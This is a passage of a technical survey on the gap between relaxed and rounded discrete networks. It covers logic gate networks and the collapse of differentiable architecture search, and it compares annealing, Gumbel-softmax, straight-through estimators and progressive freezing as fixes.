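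This theorem says that the blended program approaches the hard program with the highest scores. It doesn't say that the hard program is any good. (The console that Maier and colleagues actually built uses the straight-through estimator, so its outputs match the hard machine exactly at any temperature.)

### A network that is 99% certain of every gate

As the previous section mentioned, Gerlach proved that argmax can fall short even when the relaxed network is optimal and every neuron puts almost all its probability on one gate.

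The proof uses a network of N neurons. Each neuron has two candidate gates, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1, and gives the second gate a weight of m/N, where m is a fixed whole number and N is greater than 2m. The network adds up the neurons' outputs, multiplies the sum by a target value z and divides by m. The relaxed sum is N × m/N = m, so the relaxed network outputs exactly z.

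Take N = 100, m = 1 and z = 0.64. Suppose the label is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest, whatever the input. The relaxed network outputs 0.64, which is optimal under squared loss because it is the average label. Every neuron assigns 99% probability to the gate that outputs 0, so argmax chooses that gate for all 100 neurons and the rounded network outputs 0.

| Network | Output | Risk |
|---|---|---|
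| Relaxed | 0.64 | 0.2304 |
| Rounded by argmax | 0 | 0.6400 |
| Best discrete (exactly one neuron outputs 1) | 0.64 | 0.2304 |
| Average over random rounding | varies | 0.6359 |

The excess risk is 0.64² = 0.4096, and it doesn't shrink as the network grows. With 10,000 neurons, each would be 99.99% certain, but argmax would still add 0.4096 to the risk. No measure of certainty computed one neuron at a time can detect the problem. The best discrete network matches the relaxed one exactly, so the loss comes from argmax, which does slightly worse than choosing the gates at random.

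The Lipschitz bound holds. Each neuron moves by only 0.01, but the moves all go in the same direction and add up to 1, which shifts the output by 0.64.

The method of conditional expectations would find the best discrete network in this example, and the expectations are easy to calculate because the neurons are identical. As the method sets one neuron after another to 0, the expected number of 1s among the rest falls, reaching one half after 50 neurons. Outputting 1 is then as good as outputting 0, so the method sets either the 50th or the 51st neuron to 1 and all the others to 0.

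The result doesn't depend on a single neuron changing the network's output by 0.64, because the theorem holds for any fixed m. With m = 50 and N = 5,000, each neuron contributes only 0.0128 and is still 99% certain, and argmax loses just as much. Training might still never produce such a network. The relaxed problem has other optimal solutions, including one that puts all its weight on the best discrete network, which argmax would leave unchanged. The theorem doesn't determine which solution gradient descent would find. It shows that certainty about individual gates doesn't guarantee in general that rounding is harmless, but the damage in trained networks has to be measured.

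### Uncertainty about the whole network

The 100 neurons look certain one at a time, but the network as a whole is not. If each neuron draws its gate independently, the chance that all of them output 0 is

(1 − m/N)^N = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Argmax picks the most probable configuration, which has a probability of 0.37. The 100 configurations with exactly one neuron at 1 are all optimal, and their combined probability is very slightly higher. Argmax picks none of them because each has only a small share of that probability.

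Entropy measures this uncertainty, provided that it covers whole configurations. If configuration c has probability P(c), the entropy is H = −Σ P(c)·log P(c), using natural logarithms. This is the average of −log P(c), and every term is at least −log P_max, where P_max is the probability of the most likely configuration. So H ≥ −log P_max, which rearranges to P_max ≥ exp(−H), and

discarded probability = 1 − P_max ≤ 1 − exp(−H) ≤ H.

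Hu and colleagues use this bound to justify penalizing the entropy of whole programs during training.

In Gerlach's example, each neuron has an entropy of about 0.056. For independent choices, the entropy of the whole network is the sum over all the neurons, which is 5.6. The formula then guarantees only that argmax discards at most 99.6% of the probability, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Using the average entropy per neuron instead would give a bound of 5.4%, but this is incorrect because the average doesn't account for the number of neurons.

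To keep 95% of the probability on one configuration, each of 100 equally certain neurons would have to be about 99.95% certain. In the first section's digit network, which has 384,000 gates, each gate could have only about a one in 7.5 million chance of differing from its top choice. Few networks are likely to meet that standard, but rounding may still be harmless because many configurations may produce the same outputs. If the losses of all the discrete networks lie within a range of width B, the argmax network's loss differs from their average by at most B times the discarded probability, and the real difference may be far smaller. Connecting that average to a blended logic network's relaxed loss also requires the L(V + P) bound.

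In trained networks, certainty about individual gates is also a poor predictor of how much rounding them changes the loss. Gerlach took logic networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, fixed one neuron at a time to its argmax gate and measured the change in loss. Across the convolutional layers of two designs, the rank correlation between a neuron's entropy and that change ranged from 0.02 to 0.45. A simple estimate, which multiplies the neuron's effect on the loss by the change in its output, did much better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. But the estimate was unreliable for choosing a different gate, because the gates with the best predicted effect tended to change the neuron's output a great deal, and the estimate is accurate only for small changes.

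## Why did differentiable architecture search collapse?

Differentiable architecture search uses gradient descent to choose how the parts of a neural network connect. Its failures are unusually well studied because the relaxed network often kept improving while the designs rounded from it got worse. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) introduced the best-known version in *DARTS*. Earlier searches had to evaluate many separate designs, and two leading ones took 2,000 and 3,150 days of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 1.5 to 4 days for DARTS.

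### From blended network to finished design

DARTS designs a small module, called a cell, and stacks copies of it to form the network. Each cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it and passes them through four intermediate nodes. Each node receives an edge from both inputs and from every earlier node, which makes 14 edges, and each edge has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions, which slide small trainable filters over an image, and two are pooling operations, which take the maximum or average of each small patch. The last two are a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, and a "zero" operation, which means no connection. DARTS designs two types of cell, one of which shrinks the image, and together they allow about 10 to the power 18 designs.

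During the search, every edge runs all eight operations and adds up their outputs, using softmax weights like those of the blended logic gates. Researchers call the resulting relaxed model a supernet. It has two sets of trainable numbers: the architecture parameters α, which are the logits behind the softmax weights, and the ordinary network weights w inside the convolutions. DARTS trains them on separate halves of the training data, with the aim

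minimize L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) minimizes L_train(w, α) over w.

α should give the lowest loss on the validation half once w has adapted to it on the training half. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network after every change in α, so DARTS alternates single steps, updating α and then w. The first-order version uses less compute because it treats w as fixed while updating α. The second-order version estimates how one training step would change w.

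Training the two sets of numbers on separate halves of the data mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained both sets on all the data, in two different ways, the resulting designs had test errors of 3.56% and 4.16% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, worse than the 3.29% from random search.

After 50 epochs (passes through the data), DARTS rounds the supernet by keeping the two strongest operations at each intermediate node. The two must come from different earlier nodes. A finished cell has four intermediate nodes and therefore eight operations. DARTS excludes the zero operation from this selection, partly because its weight is arbitrary. Raising that weight only shrinks the signal, and a normalization step then restores the signal's scale.

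Liu and colleagues then discard w. They build a larger network from the chosen cells, stacking 20 instead of 8, and train it from random weights for 600 epochs. The test error is 3.00% with cells from the first-order search and 2.76% with cells from the second-order search. They acknowledge that the continuous and discrete designs might not match, and suggest lowering the softmax temperature during the search.

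### Longer searches, worse designs

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) exposed the problem in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* by running DARTS on smaller sets of candidate operations, which should have made the search easier. In one test, each edge could be only a convolution or a skip connection, and DARTS chose skip connections for almost every edge. In another, the choice was between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell, and test error in that setting was about 7%.

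They also built a search space of only 81 designs and trained them all in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best design, but from around epoch 40 it moved to worse ones. The supernet's validation error levelled off without rising, so nobody watching it would have noticed a problem.

*DARTS+* (2019) likewise found that longer searches produced more skip connections and worse designs. Changing the learning rate, the data split or the regularization of the skips only delayed the collapse. *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022) cites an experiment by Bi and colleagues in which every edge of one type of cell was a skip after about 200 epochs.

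A skip has no trainable weights, so a design full of skips is a shallow network that can't compute much. In *Fair DARTS*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) ran the search directly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The resulting design used skips in 11 of 19 layers, which effectively removed those layers, and the finished network classified 66.4% of images correctly.

*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) tested whether skip connections caused the collapse by comparing five searches that included them with five that did not. In the searches that included them, test error closely followed the share of skip connections in the design. Performance stayed steady without them, even as the search got longer.

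### Sharp curvature

Zela and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the validation loss. Rounding moves α from the point reached in training to a nearby discrete design. If the loss rises steeply around that point, rounding could increase it a lot.

They measured steepness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to α. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Near a minimum, moving α by a small distance d raises the loss by at most about ½λd². With d = 1, this limit would be 0.05 for λ = 0.1 and 0.5 for λ = 1. The formula is only a rough guide to the effect of rounding, because rounding is a large move that can take a softmax weight from below 0.2 to 1.

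During ordinary searches, the curvature λ rose as the designs got worse. Across 24 designs from one search space, its correlation with test error was 0.867. Rounding a supernet without retraining it never caused a large drop in accuracy when the curvature was low.

Their early-stopping rule averages λ over neighboring epochs and ends the search if it has risen by more than a third in five epochs. It then returns the design from five epochs earlier. The rule lowered the average error in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset they tried. When the candidates included noise, for example, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.95% to 4.17%.

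Regularization during the search, such as a stronger penalty on large weights, also kept λ low and improved the designs. In matching the two images of a stereo pair, stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) raised the supernet's validation error from 3.28 to 7.45 but lowered the retrained design's test error from 3.37 to 2.33. A worse relaxed model therefore led to a better discrete design, although the augmentation also made the supernet's training harder, which may explain part of its higher error.

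SmoothDARTS (Chen and Hsieh, 2020) is based on the same reasoning. It adds random noise to α while w is being trained, so that the network learns to tolerate small changes in the blend.

High curvature doesn't always lead to a bad design, though. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) added random noise during the search. λ still grew clearly, but the designs from the last epoch performed better than those from a method by Zela and colleagues that adjusts regularization to keep λ low. A rule that stops the search whenever λ rises would have missed these designs. Curvature also doesn't explain why the search favors skips in particular.

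### Skips as training aids

Chu and colleagues proposed in *Fair DARTS* that the search favors skips because they have an unfair advantage over other operations. When a skip runs alongside a convolution, the edge outputs the convolution's result plus the unchanged input. Networks with this structure, called residual networks, are much easier to train, so the skip's weight grows early in the search. Because the softmax weights on an edge sum to 1, this growth lowers the convolution's weight. Rounding then keeps the skip and removes the convolution that made it useful.

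Fair DARTS replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each operation, so that raising one weight no longer lowered the others. It also added a loss term that pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, and kept the operations whose weights were above a threshold. On ImageNet, the search removed only one layer, and accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 66.4% for DARTS. Fair DARTS made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

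The paper identified a separate problem with near-ties. On one edge, the weights of seven operations ranged from 0.112 to 0.176, with the second-highest at 0.174. Rounding kept the highest-weighted operation and discarded the second, although the difference is too small to show which is better.

In the follow-up *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued that the skip has an advantage because it helps the supernet train as well as being a candidate for the final design. If a layer outputs f(X) + βX, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by f′(X) + β. Over many layers, a small β can make the gradient vanish, so a larger one helps the early layers learn. When they made β trainable in a standard residual network, it was close to 1 within 40 epochs, whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

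*Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) compared networks in which 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations were skips, and found that networks with more skips trained faster. Gradient descent can therefore lower the supernet's loss quickly by increasing the weights of skips, even if the finished design would do better with convolutions.

*DARTS-* separates the two roles by adding an extra skip connection to every edge. The extra skip's coefficient starts at 1 and fades to 0 by the end of the search, so the candidate skip doesn't have to keep the gradients flowing. Its test error on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.63%, compared with 2.91% for DARTS, and varied much less between runs.

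*Λ-DARTS* (2022) adds that all cells of a type share one α even though they need different operations. In its analysis, the best cells near the input consisted mostly of convolutions and those near the output mostly of skips. The gradients for skips were larger on average, so the shared α shifted towards skips.

### Misread weights

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, questioned whether a large weight indicates a good operation. (NAS stands for neural architecture search, and this is a different group from the Wang and colleagues of the previous section.) To test an operation, they made it the only one on an edge, trained the rest of the supernet until it settled, and measured the supernet's accuracy. In the search space with only convolutions and skips, skips had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges, but convolution was the better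 choice on half of the edges. The weights therefore favored the wrong operation on at least five edges.

They also argue that a better supernet puts more weight on skips. In a residual network, successive layers seem to refine an estimate of the same ideal output, rather than each producing something new. The supernet behaves similarly. Swapping two edges in every cell lowered its accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skips, lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 9.8%.

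Let m be the ideal output, x the input to an edge and c the output of its convolution. The skip outputs x. If the errors x − m and c − m are uncorrelated, the blend with the lowest error variance has

skip weight = Var(c − m) / (Var(c − m) + Var(x − m)).

The full formula also subtracts the covariance of the errors from each variance. The operation with the smaller error gets the larger weight. This is usually the skip, because x is a full blend that earlier edges produced to estimate m, while c comes from a single operation. As the supernet improves, x gets closer to m and the skip gets more weight. Wang and colleagues observed that the gap between skip and convolution weights grew during training as validation accuracy rose.

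Suppose the error variance is 1 for x and 4 for c. The skip gets a weight of 0.8 and the convolution 0.2, so the blend's error variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. Although the convolution has the smaller weight, without it the edge would pass on x with an error variance of 1. If every edge becomes a skip, none of them improves the estimate.

This argument explains why skips get large weights, but it doesn't prove that the convolution is the better choice. In the example, keeping only the convolution would raise the variance to 4 unless further training improved the convolution. Finding the edges where a convolution would do better requires measurement.

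Training the supernet again for every candidate is expensive, so Wang and colleagues use a cheaper test, which they call perturbation-based selection:

1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove each of its operations in turn, leaving the others in place, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy.
3. Keep the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most.
4. Train the supernet for a few more epochs, then move on to the next edge.

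The method chooses which edges to keep in a similar way. Applied to ordinary DARTS supernets, it reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00%, the first-order result, to 2.61%. Second-order search had already reached 2.76%.

A control experiment kept the extra training but went back to choosing the operations with the largest weights. The error was 2.85%, so about 0.15 points of the improvement came from the extra training and 0.24 from the removal test.

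Another experiment kept all the softmax weights equal throughout the search and used only the removal test. The error was 2.87%, lower than the 3.00% from trained weights and argmax. On NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that lists the accuracy of all 15,625 designs in a small search space, ordinary DARTS had an error of 45.7%. The removal test reduced it to 11.89% with trained weights and 6.20% with equal ones, so training α increased the error there.

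### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the methods' test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, on the four small search spaces of Zela and colleagues. S1 offers two operations per edge that an earlier search had ranked highly. S2 offers a convolution or a skip, S3 adds the zero operation to those two, and S4 offers a convolution or noise. Subbotko (2026) collected the results in *MIDAS*.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
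|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Stronger regularization (Zela and colleagues) | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
| Extra skip that fades out (*DARTS-*) | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| Removal test (Wang and colleagues) | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |

The removal test shows that much of the collapse came from how DARTS chose final designs from its supernets. On S2 and S4, argmax chose terrible designs from the same kind of supernet that gave good ones under the removal test. Changing the selection rule couldn't have helped this much if training had destroyed all the useful information.

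In S1, by contrast, the removal test lowered the error only to 3.50%. The same test lowered it to 2.86% when Wang and colleagues kept the softmax weights equal during training. Training those weights seems to have damaged the supernet itself, so a better way of choosing operations from it could recover only part of the lost accuracy.

S4 is a problem for any explanation that depends on skips, because skips aren't among its candidates. Random noise doesn't help training and is a poor estimate of the ideal output, so neither the training-aid account nor the variance argument predicts that it would win. The extra skip in *DARTS-* still cut the error in S4 from 7.20% to 2.86%, so some of its benefit must come from something other than removing a candidate skip's unfair advantage.

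The explanations are mostly compatible. The skip's role in training and the variance argument give reasons for its large weight, and curvature partly predicts when rounding will go badly. They share the mistake of treating the largest weight as a sign of the best operation, and the S4 results show that this assumption can fail even without skips.

### The collapse in 2025 and 2026

The basic method is still in use. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the method's core idea as replacing a discrete operation with a continuous mixture of all the candidates. The original version still collapses. When Subbotko ran it for 100 epochs, the cell filled with skip connections. Subbotko says instability still limits the use of differentiable search.

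*MIDAS* calculates a separate set of operation weights for each image and averages them over many images before rounding. It did not collapse in a 100-epoch search, and its errors on S1 to S4 were between 2.49% and 2.81%. On NAS-Bench-201, three of four searches found a design with 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best possible is 94.37%.

In a control experiment in the same paper, most of the improvement over DARTS came from the search settings. Designs from DARTS averaged 54.3% on that benchmark with the usual settings and about 89% with those of *MIDAS*. The *MIDAS* settings include a penalty on large weights that is ten times as strong and a hidden patch in each training image. Zela and colleagues had recommended both kinds of regularization in 2019. The new method added the remaining five points, bringing the *MIDAS* average to 94.2%.

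Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025), in *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation*, treat the dominance of skip connections and the mismatch at rounding as separate problems. They extend the variance argument to three operations and add a loss term that pushes the values of α down, which limits how far the skip's weight can exceed the others. They also want the weights to be further apart at the end of the search, so that argmax has a clear winner.

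Their measurements suggest that a wide gap between the top two weights doesn't necessarily mean the search picked the right option. On the edge where those weights were closest, the average gap was 0.06 for DARTS, 0.01 for their method and 0.001 for a rival called β-DARTS. But in the results that Subbotko collected, β-DARTS made nearly perfect choices, finding designs with 94.36% accuracy on the same benchmark, while DARTS made the worst choices, finding designs with 54.3%.

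Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025) return to curvature in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)*. They found that changing one operation in an accurate finished design from NAS-Bench-201 usually gives another accurate design, while less accurate designs have more varied neighbors. A wrong choice on one edge should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the search has reached a good region. They changed the update of α to favor such flat regions, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 3.60 points across several search methods.

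*DNAD* (2025) changes the rounding step instead. It warns that comparing operations with very similar weights may be unfair, and removes an operation only when its contribution has become negligible. This work has not identified a single cause, and the fixes still change either how the supernet is trained or how the final architecture is selected from it.

### What carries over to interpretability

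Interpretability researchers also use learned values to decide which parts of a model matter. A softmax weight or a mask reflects how gradient descent used a part while all the other parts were running. It doesn't measure how well the part would work alone, or how much worse the model would perform without it. This warning seems to apply to language models too, but that is an inference, because the architecture experiments used image classifiers and small search spaces.

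Removing a part and measuring the effect is more direct evidence of its importance, but it can mislead too. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change little, so both will look unimportant. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by making one decision at a time and measuring again after each, much as the method of conditional expectations recalculates after every choice.

Skip connections gained weight partly by helping the convolutions train, which contributed to the collapse. This is less of a concern for circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues keep the language model's weights frozen when they search for a circuit, so a connection can't get a high mask value by helping those weights learn.

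A bigger difference is that architecture search retrains the final network, keeping the wiring it chose but discarding the weights optimized during the search. The retrained network's test error shows whether the search picked a good design, which is close to measuring the discrete optimality gap, but it doesn't show whether the rounded supernet behaves like the relaxed one. The closest evidence on that is the accuracy drop that Zela and colleagues measured before retraining.

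Retraining can also hide damage from rounding, because the new weights adapt to the rounded design. The logic gate networks of Yousefi and colleagues involve a larger search of the same form, but their gates have no weights that could adapt after rounding. Retraining isn't an option for a circuit meant to describe a language model either, because with new weights the circuit would describe a different model.

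## Do annealing and discrete forward passes close the gap?

Logic gate networks are a good test of methods for closing the discretization gap, because retraining can't hide the damage caused by rounding. Researchers have tried lowering the temperature, adding random noise to the choice of gate, using hard choices during training, and fixing gates before training ends. Some of these methods nearly close the gap, and one removes it by construction, but the rounded networks don't always improve.

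### Lowering the temperature

Annealing starts training at a high temperature τ and gradually lowers it, so that each blend is close to a single gate when it is rounded. At each step, gradient descent reduces the loss of the current blend.

A low temperature can lock in a gate too early. Suppose a neuron mixes two gates that give opposite outputs, and the weaker one has weight q. The gradient on its logit is proportional to q(1 − q)/τ. If its logit is 1 below the other gate's, this factor is about 0.2 at temperature τ = 1 but only 0.00000004 at τ = 0.05. A gate that falls behind early therefore has almost no chance of catching up at the lower temperature, even if it would have been the better choice.

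Kim tested blended networks at five fixed temperatures, without annealing, on handwritten digits with pixels converted to 0 or 1. Six-layer networks with a temperature of 1 or less ended training with no measurable gap. At a temperature of 2, the gap reached 24 percentage points during training but ended at 0.6. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes the same pattern, with a noticeable gap early in training that fell below 0.1 points by the end. Ordinary blended training can therefore close most of the gap on its own if it runs long enough.

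The gap also depends on whether it is measured on training or test data. Yousefi and colleagues trained ordinary blended networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly both before and after rounding, but rounding lowered their test accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Sampling gates with Gumbel noise

The Gumbel-Softmax adds randomness to the choice of gate. For each neuron, it works as follows:

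1. For every gate i, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise Gᵢ = −log(−log u).
2. Add the noise to the gate's logit, giving θᵢ + Gᵢ.
3. Apply the softmax with temperature τ to the noisy logits, and use the results as the weights of the blend.

With this noise, the chance that gate i has the highest noisy logit is exactly its ordinary softmax weight at a temperature of 1. In the neuron from the first section, AND would have the highest noisy logit in 40% of draws, OR in 35% and XOR in 25%. Dividing all the noisy logits by τ doesn't change which is highest, so these chances are the same at every temperature.

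At a low temperature, each draw gives nearly all the weight to one gate, but the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw. At a high temperature, the gradients are steadier, but each draw spreads the weight more evenly across the gates. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) recommends starting high and annealing to a small temperature above zero. Even with annealing, gradient descent still optimizes a blend of gates. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the gradient is correct on average for the loss of the noisy blend but biased for the loss of the discrete choice.

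### Hard choices with borrowed gradients

The straight-through estimator, which takes outputs from a hard choice and gradients from a soft one, needs only a single line of code:

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft).

Here "soft" is the blend's output, "hard" is the chosen gate's output, and "stopgrad" makes the software treat the bracketed expression as a constant when it computes gradients. The two soft terms cancel, so the result equals the chosen gate's output, but its gradient is that of the blend.

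There are two common ways to choose the gate. Hard straight-through takes the gate with the largest logit, so its loss is that of the argmax network. Straight-through Gumbel takes the gate with the largest logit after noise is added, so its loss, averaged over the noise, is the expected loss of a discrete network sampled from the gate probabilities. This is the same kind of average as F in the section on guarantees, but the guarantee there covers rounding by conditional expectation, not by argmax.

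Both versions update the logits with gradients that are not the gradients of the loss they measure. For example, if the neuron from the first section receives the input 01 and has a target of 0.6, the blend outputs exactly 0.60, so its error is zero and its logits don't change. With hard straight-through, the neuron outputs 0 because AND has the largest logit. The squared error is 0.36, and the gradient raises the logits of OR and XOR until OR's exceeds AND's. The output is then 1 and the squared error is 0.16, the lowest any single gate can achieve on this input. But because 1 is above the target, the gradient now lowers OR's logit and raises AND's. The neuron keeps switching between the two gates, so its final gate depends on when training stops.

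For the Gumbel version, a lower temperature in the gradient calculation reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier (*Beyond ReinMax*, 2026). The temperature no longer has to keep the output close to discrete, so researchers can set it solely to get useful gradients. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature for outputs and a high one for gradients. Its logic gate networks used the 16 gate types more evenly with this method than with the others it compared.

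### A 98% smaller gap

Yousefi and colleagues compared ordinary blended training with straight-through Gumbel on CIFAR-10. Their main networks had 12 layers of 256,000 gates each, and they limited each experiment to 48 hours on a GPU. With τ = 1, the Gumbel networks had a discretization gap 98% smaller than the blended ones and matched the blended network's best rounded accuracy in 4.75 times fewer training steps. Drawing the noise made each step about 5% slower, so training was 4.5 times faster overall.

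The blended networks' gap widened as the number of layers rose from 6 to 12, while the Gumbel networks' gap stayed small. Neurons that were still about as undecided as newly created ones made up 49.8% of the blended network and none of the Gumbel network.

The blended network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so the 98% figure compares the two methods at a fixed training time. With more time, the blended network's gap might have shrunk further, as it did in *LILogic Net*.

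They also ran the Gumbel-Softmax without the straight-through step to find out how much of the improvement came from the noise. The noise alone reduced the gap. Adding hard choices reduced it further but slowed training slightly.

They then trained straight-through Gumbel networks at nine temperatures. The best accuracy was 57.8%, at τ = 1. Training was fastest at τ = 0.25, where the networks took 440,000 steps to come within 1% of their best accuracy (57.3%), compared with 918,000 steps at τ = 1. Accuracy was lower at both extremes: 54.7% at τ = 0.01 and 49.0% at τ = 2. The gap was small at every temperature, so temperature mainly affected how quickly and how well the networks trained.

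### Does smoothing explain the improvement?

Yousefi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a smoother loss. Their explanation resembles the curvature account of architecture search, in which rounding does less damage where the loss is flat. They support it with a lemma about the average loss under Gumbel noise:

average loss with noise = loss without noise + (π² / 12τ²) · tr(H) + a remainder of order 1/τ³.

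H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scaled logits θ/τ, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction. Minimizing the left-hand side should therefore favor regions with low curvature. The coefficient π²/12τ² is about 82 at τ = 0.1 and 0.2 at τ = 2. The paper concludes from this that the loss is smoothed strongly at low temperatures and hardly at all at high ones.

The lemma doesn't support this conclusion for low temperatures. Its proof approximates the loss near θ/τ by a quadratic and adds noise of size G/τ, which works only if that noise is small. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which scales to about 13 at τ = 0.1. The remainder may also be larger than the curvature term, because 1/τ³ grows faster than 1/τ² as τ falls. The formula is reliable at high temperatures, where the smoothing predicted in the paper is almost zero.

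A small example shows how far off it can be. Suppose there are two options, the better one has a logit 1 higher, and the loss is the weight on the worse one.

| Temperature | Loss without noise | Lemma's estimate with noise | True average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.401 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.418 | 0.339 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0075 | 0.270 |

The estimate is close at τ = 2, but at τ = 0.1 the true average is 36 times the estimate. The noise has its largest effect at the lowest temperature, as the paper predicts, but the curvature term accounts for less than 3% of that effect. Without noise, the softmax at that temperature gives almost all the weight to the better option, so the loss is nearly flat. The noise matters because it sometimes gives the worse option the higher score, and a quadratic approximation around a flat point can't capture that.

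Another objection, from Kim, is that the lemma describes the average loss of noisy blends, but the method that Yousefi and colleagues recommend uses a single gate. For a given set of logits, the temperature τ doesn't affect which gate has the largest noisy logit, so changing it changes only the gradients, not the average loss of the sampled networks. The lemma also applies the loss directly to one set of softmax weights, whereas a deep network passes each neuron's output through many more layers.

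The curvature measurements are inconclusive. The estimated trace fell with the temperature, which fits the theory. But the estimates were negative, and a flat loss has a trace of zero, so a more negative trace doesn't mean a flatter loss. The gap was also small at every temperature, so the experiment can't show that a lower trace made it smaller.

### Noise or hard choices?

Kim separated the two ingredients by training networks with and without Gumbel noise, and with either a blend of gates or a single gate in the forward pass (the calculation of the network's output). The table gives results for six-layer networks. The gaps are in percentage points, for handwritten digits at τ = 2. The accuracies are for rounded networks on CIFAR-10, ranging from the worst to the best of five temperatures between 0.05 and 2. Kim converted the images in both datasets to 0s and 1s, so only a selection gap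 was possible.

| Forward pass | Noise | Peak gap | Final gap | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | none | 24 | 0.6 | 50.7–58.2 |
| Blend | Gumbel | 40 | 2.1 | 52.6–58.0 |
| Single gate | none | 0 | 0 | 50.9–58.1 |
| Single gate | Gumbel | 1.1 | 0.0 | 18.9–58.4 |

Hard straight-through without noise has no selection gap by definition, at any temperature or point in training, because training and testing both use the argmax gate. Noise therefore isn't necessary for closing the gap, and it isn't sufficient either, since a blend with noise can have a large gap.

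In the digit networks trained with noisy blends at τ = 1, only 45–66% of the neurons in a layer had more than 90% of their weight on one gate, compared with 84–93% with hard straight-through. Kim concludes that noise encourages the hedging described earlier.

That conclusion may not apply to harder images. In Kim's own CIFAR-10 results at τ = 2, the gap for blends peaked at 9 points without noise and 0.4 points with it, the reverse of the result for digits. Yousefi and colleagues also found that noise alone reduced the gap on CIFAR-10. The evidence that hard choices close the gap is much stronger than the evidence that noise widens it.

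Straight-through Gumbel at a low temperature has the worst accuracy in the table, 18.9%. Kim explains that the gradient then concentrates on whichever gate the noise selected, so an unlucky early draw can reinforce itself. On digits, rounding the randomly sampled networks used in training to their argmax versions raised accuracy by 40 to 59 points, but only because training had gone so badly.

Yousefi and colleagues saw no such collapse on CIFAR-10 and reached 56.6% accuracy at τ = 0.05. The length of training may explain the difference, and what Kim calls a collapse might partly be very slow learning. Yousefi's network needed about 600,000 steps to come close to 56.6%, while Kim stopped after 60,000 and used a learning rate five times as high.

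Kim's remedy, CAGE, adjusts the temperature used for gradients according to how decided the network is. It averages the largest softmax weight over all neurons to get a confidence c, smooths it over time, and sets

gradient temperature = 3 − 2.5 × (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16).

CAGE sets the temperature to 3 for a network whose 16 gates all have equal weight and to 0.5 for one that puts all its weight on one gate. This is a form of annealing, but it affects only the gradients, so it can't create a gap when the forward pass uses the argmax gate. With CAGE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 57.6% and 58.1% for hard straight-through and between 58.0% and 58.6% for the Gumbel version.

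### Deeper networks with no gap

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used hard straight-through in networks of up to 150 layers. The circuit that runs during training is the same one that remains after rounding, so there is no gap at any depth.

Networks with the usual random wiring still got worse as they got deeper. With 12,000 gates per layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.6% with 4 layers (48,000 gates) to 47.9% with 150 layers (1.8 million gates).

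The paper traces the problem to the wiring. In a randomly wired network, an early gate soon has a path to nearly every output, and the gradients from those outputs can cancel or fade. The proposed design gives each gate one input from the matching gate in the previous layer and one directly from the original image, so each chain of gates leads to a single output. With this wiring, accuracy rose from 53.6% at 4 layers to 56.5% at 150. In a trained 100-layer network, 88% of the gates passed on the value from the previous layer, and most of the rest combined it with a bit from the image.

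Rüttgers and colleagues instead attribute both rounding errors and the harm from added depth to the 16-weight description of each gate, which their method replaces with four numbers. When An and colleagues reimplemented that method with random wiring, accuracy fell from 50.2% at 4 layers to 22.7% at 150. An and colleagues caution that their version doesn't reproduce the original experiments, so this isn't a decisive test of the four-number method. Still, the randomly wired networks show that something other than rounding can make a discrete network inaccurate.

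### Freezing gates during training

Progressive freezing rounds part of the network while the rest is still training. The remaining neurons then receive exact 0s and 1s from the frozen ones and can adjust to them. However, a gate frozen too early may be the wrong one, and later training can't correct it.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, freeze the layers that process local patches of an image, starting with the one closest to the input. When the average entropy of a layer's gate weights stops changing, they round the whole layer by argmax and move on to the next. The final layers stay blended until the end. They prefer this to Gumbel noise because a frozen layer passes on the actual rounding errors, while random noise has a different distribution from those errors.

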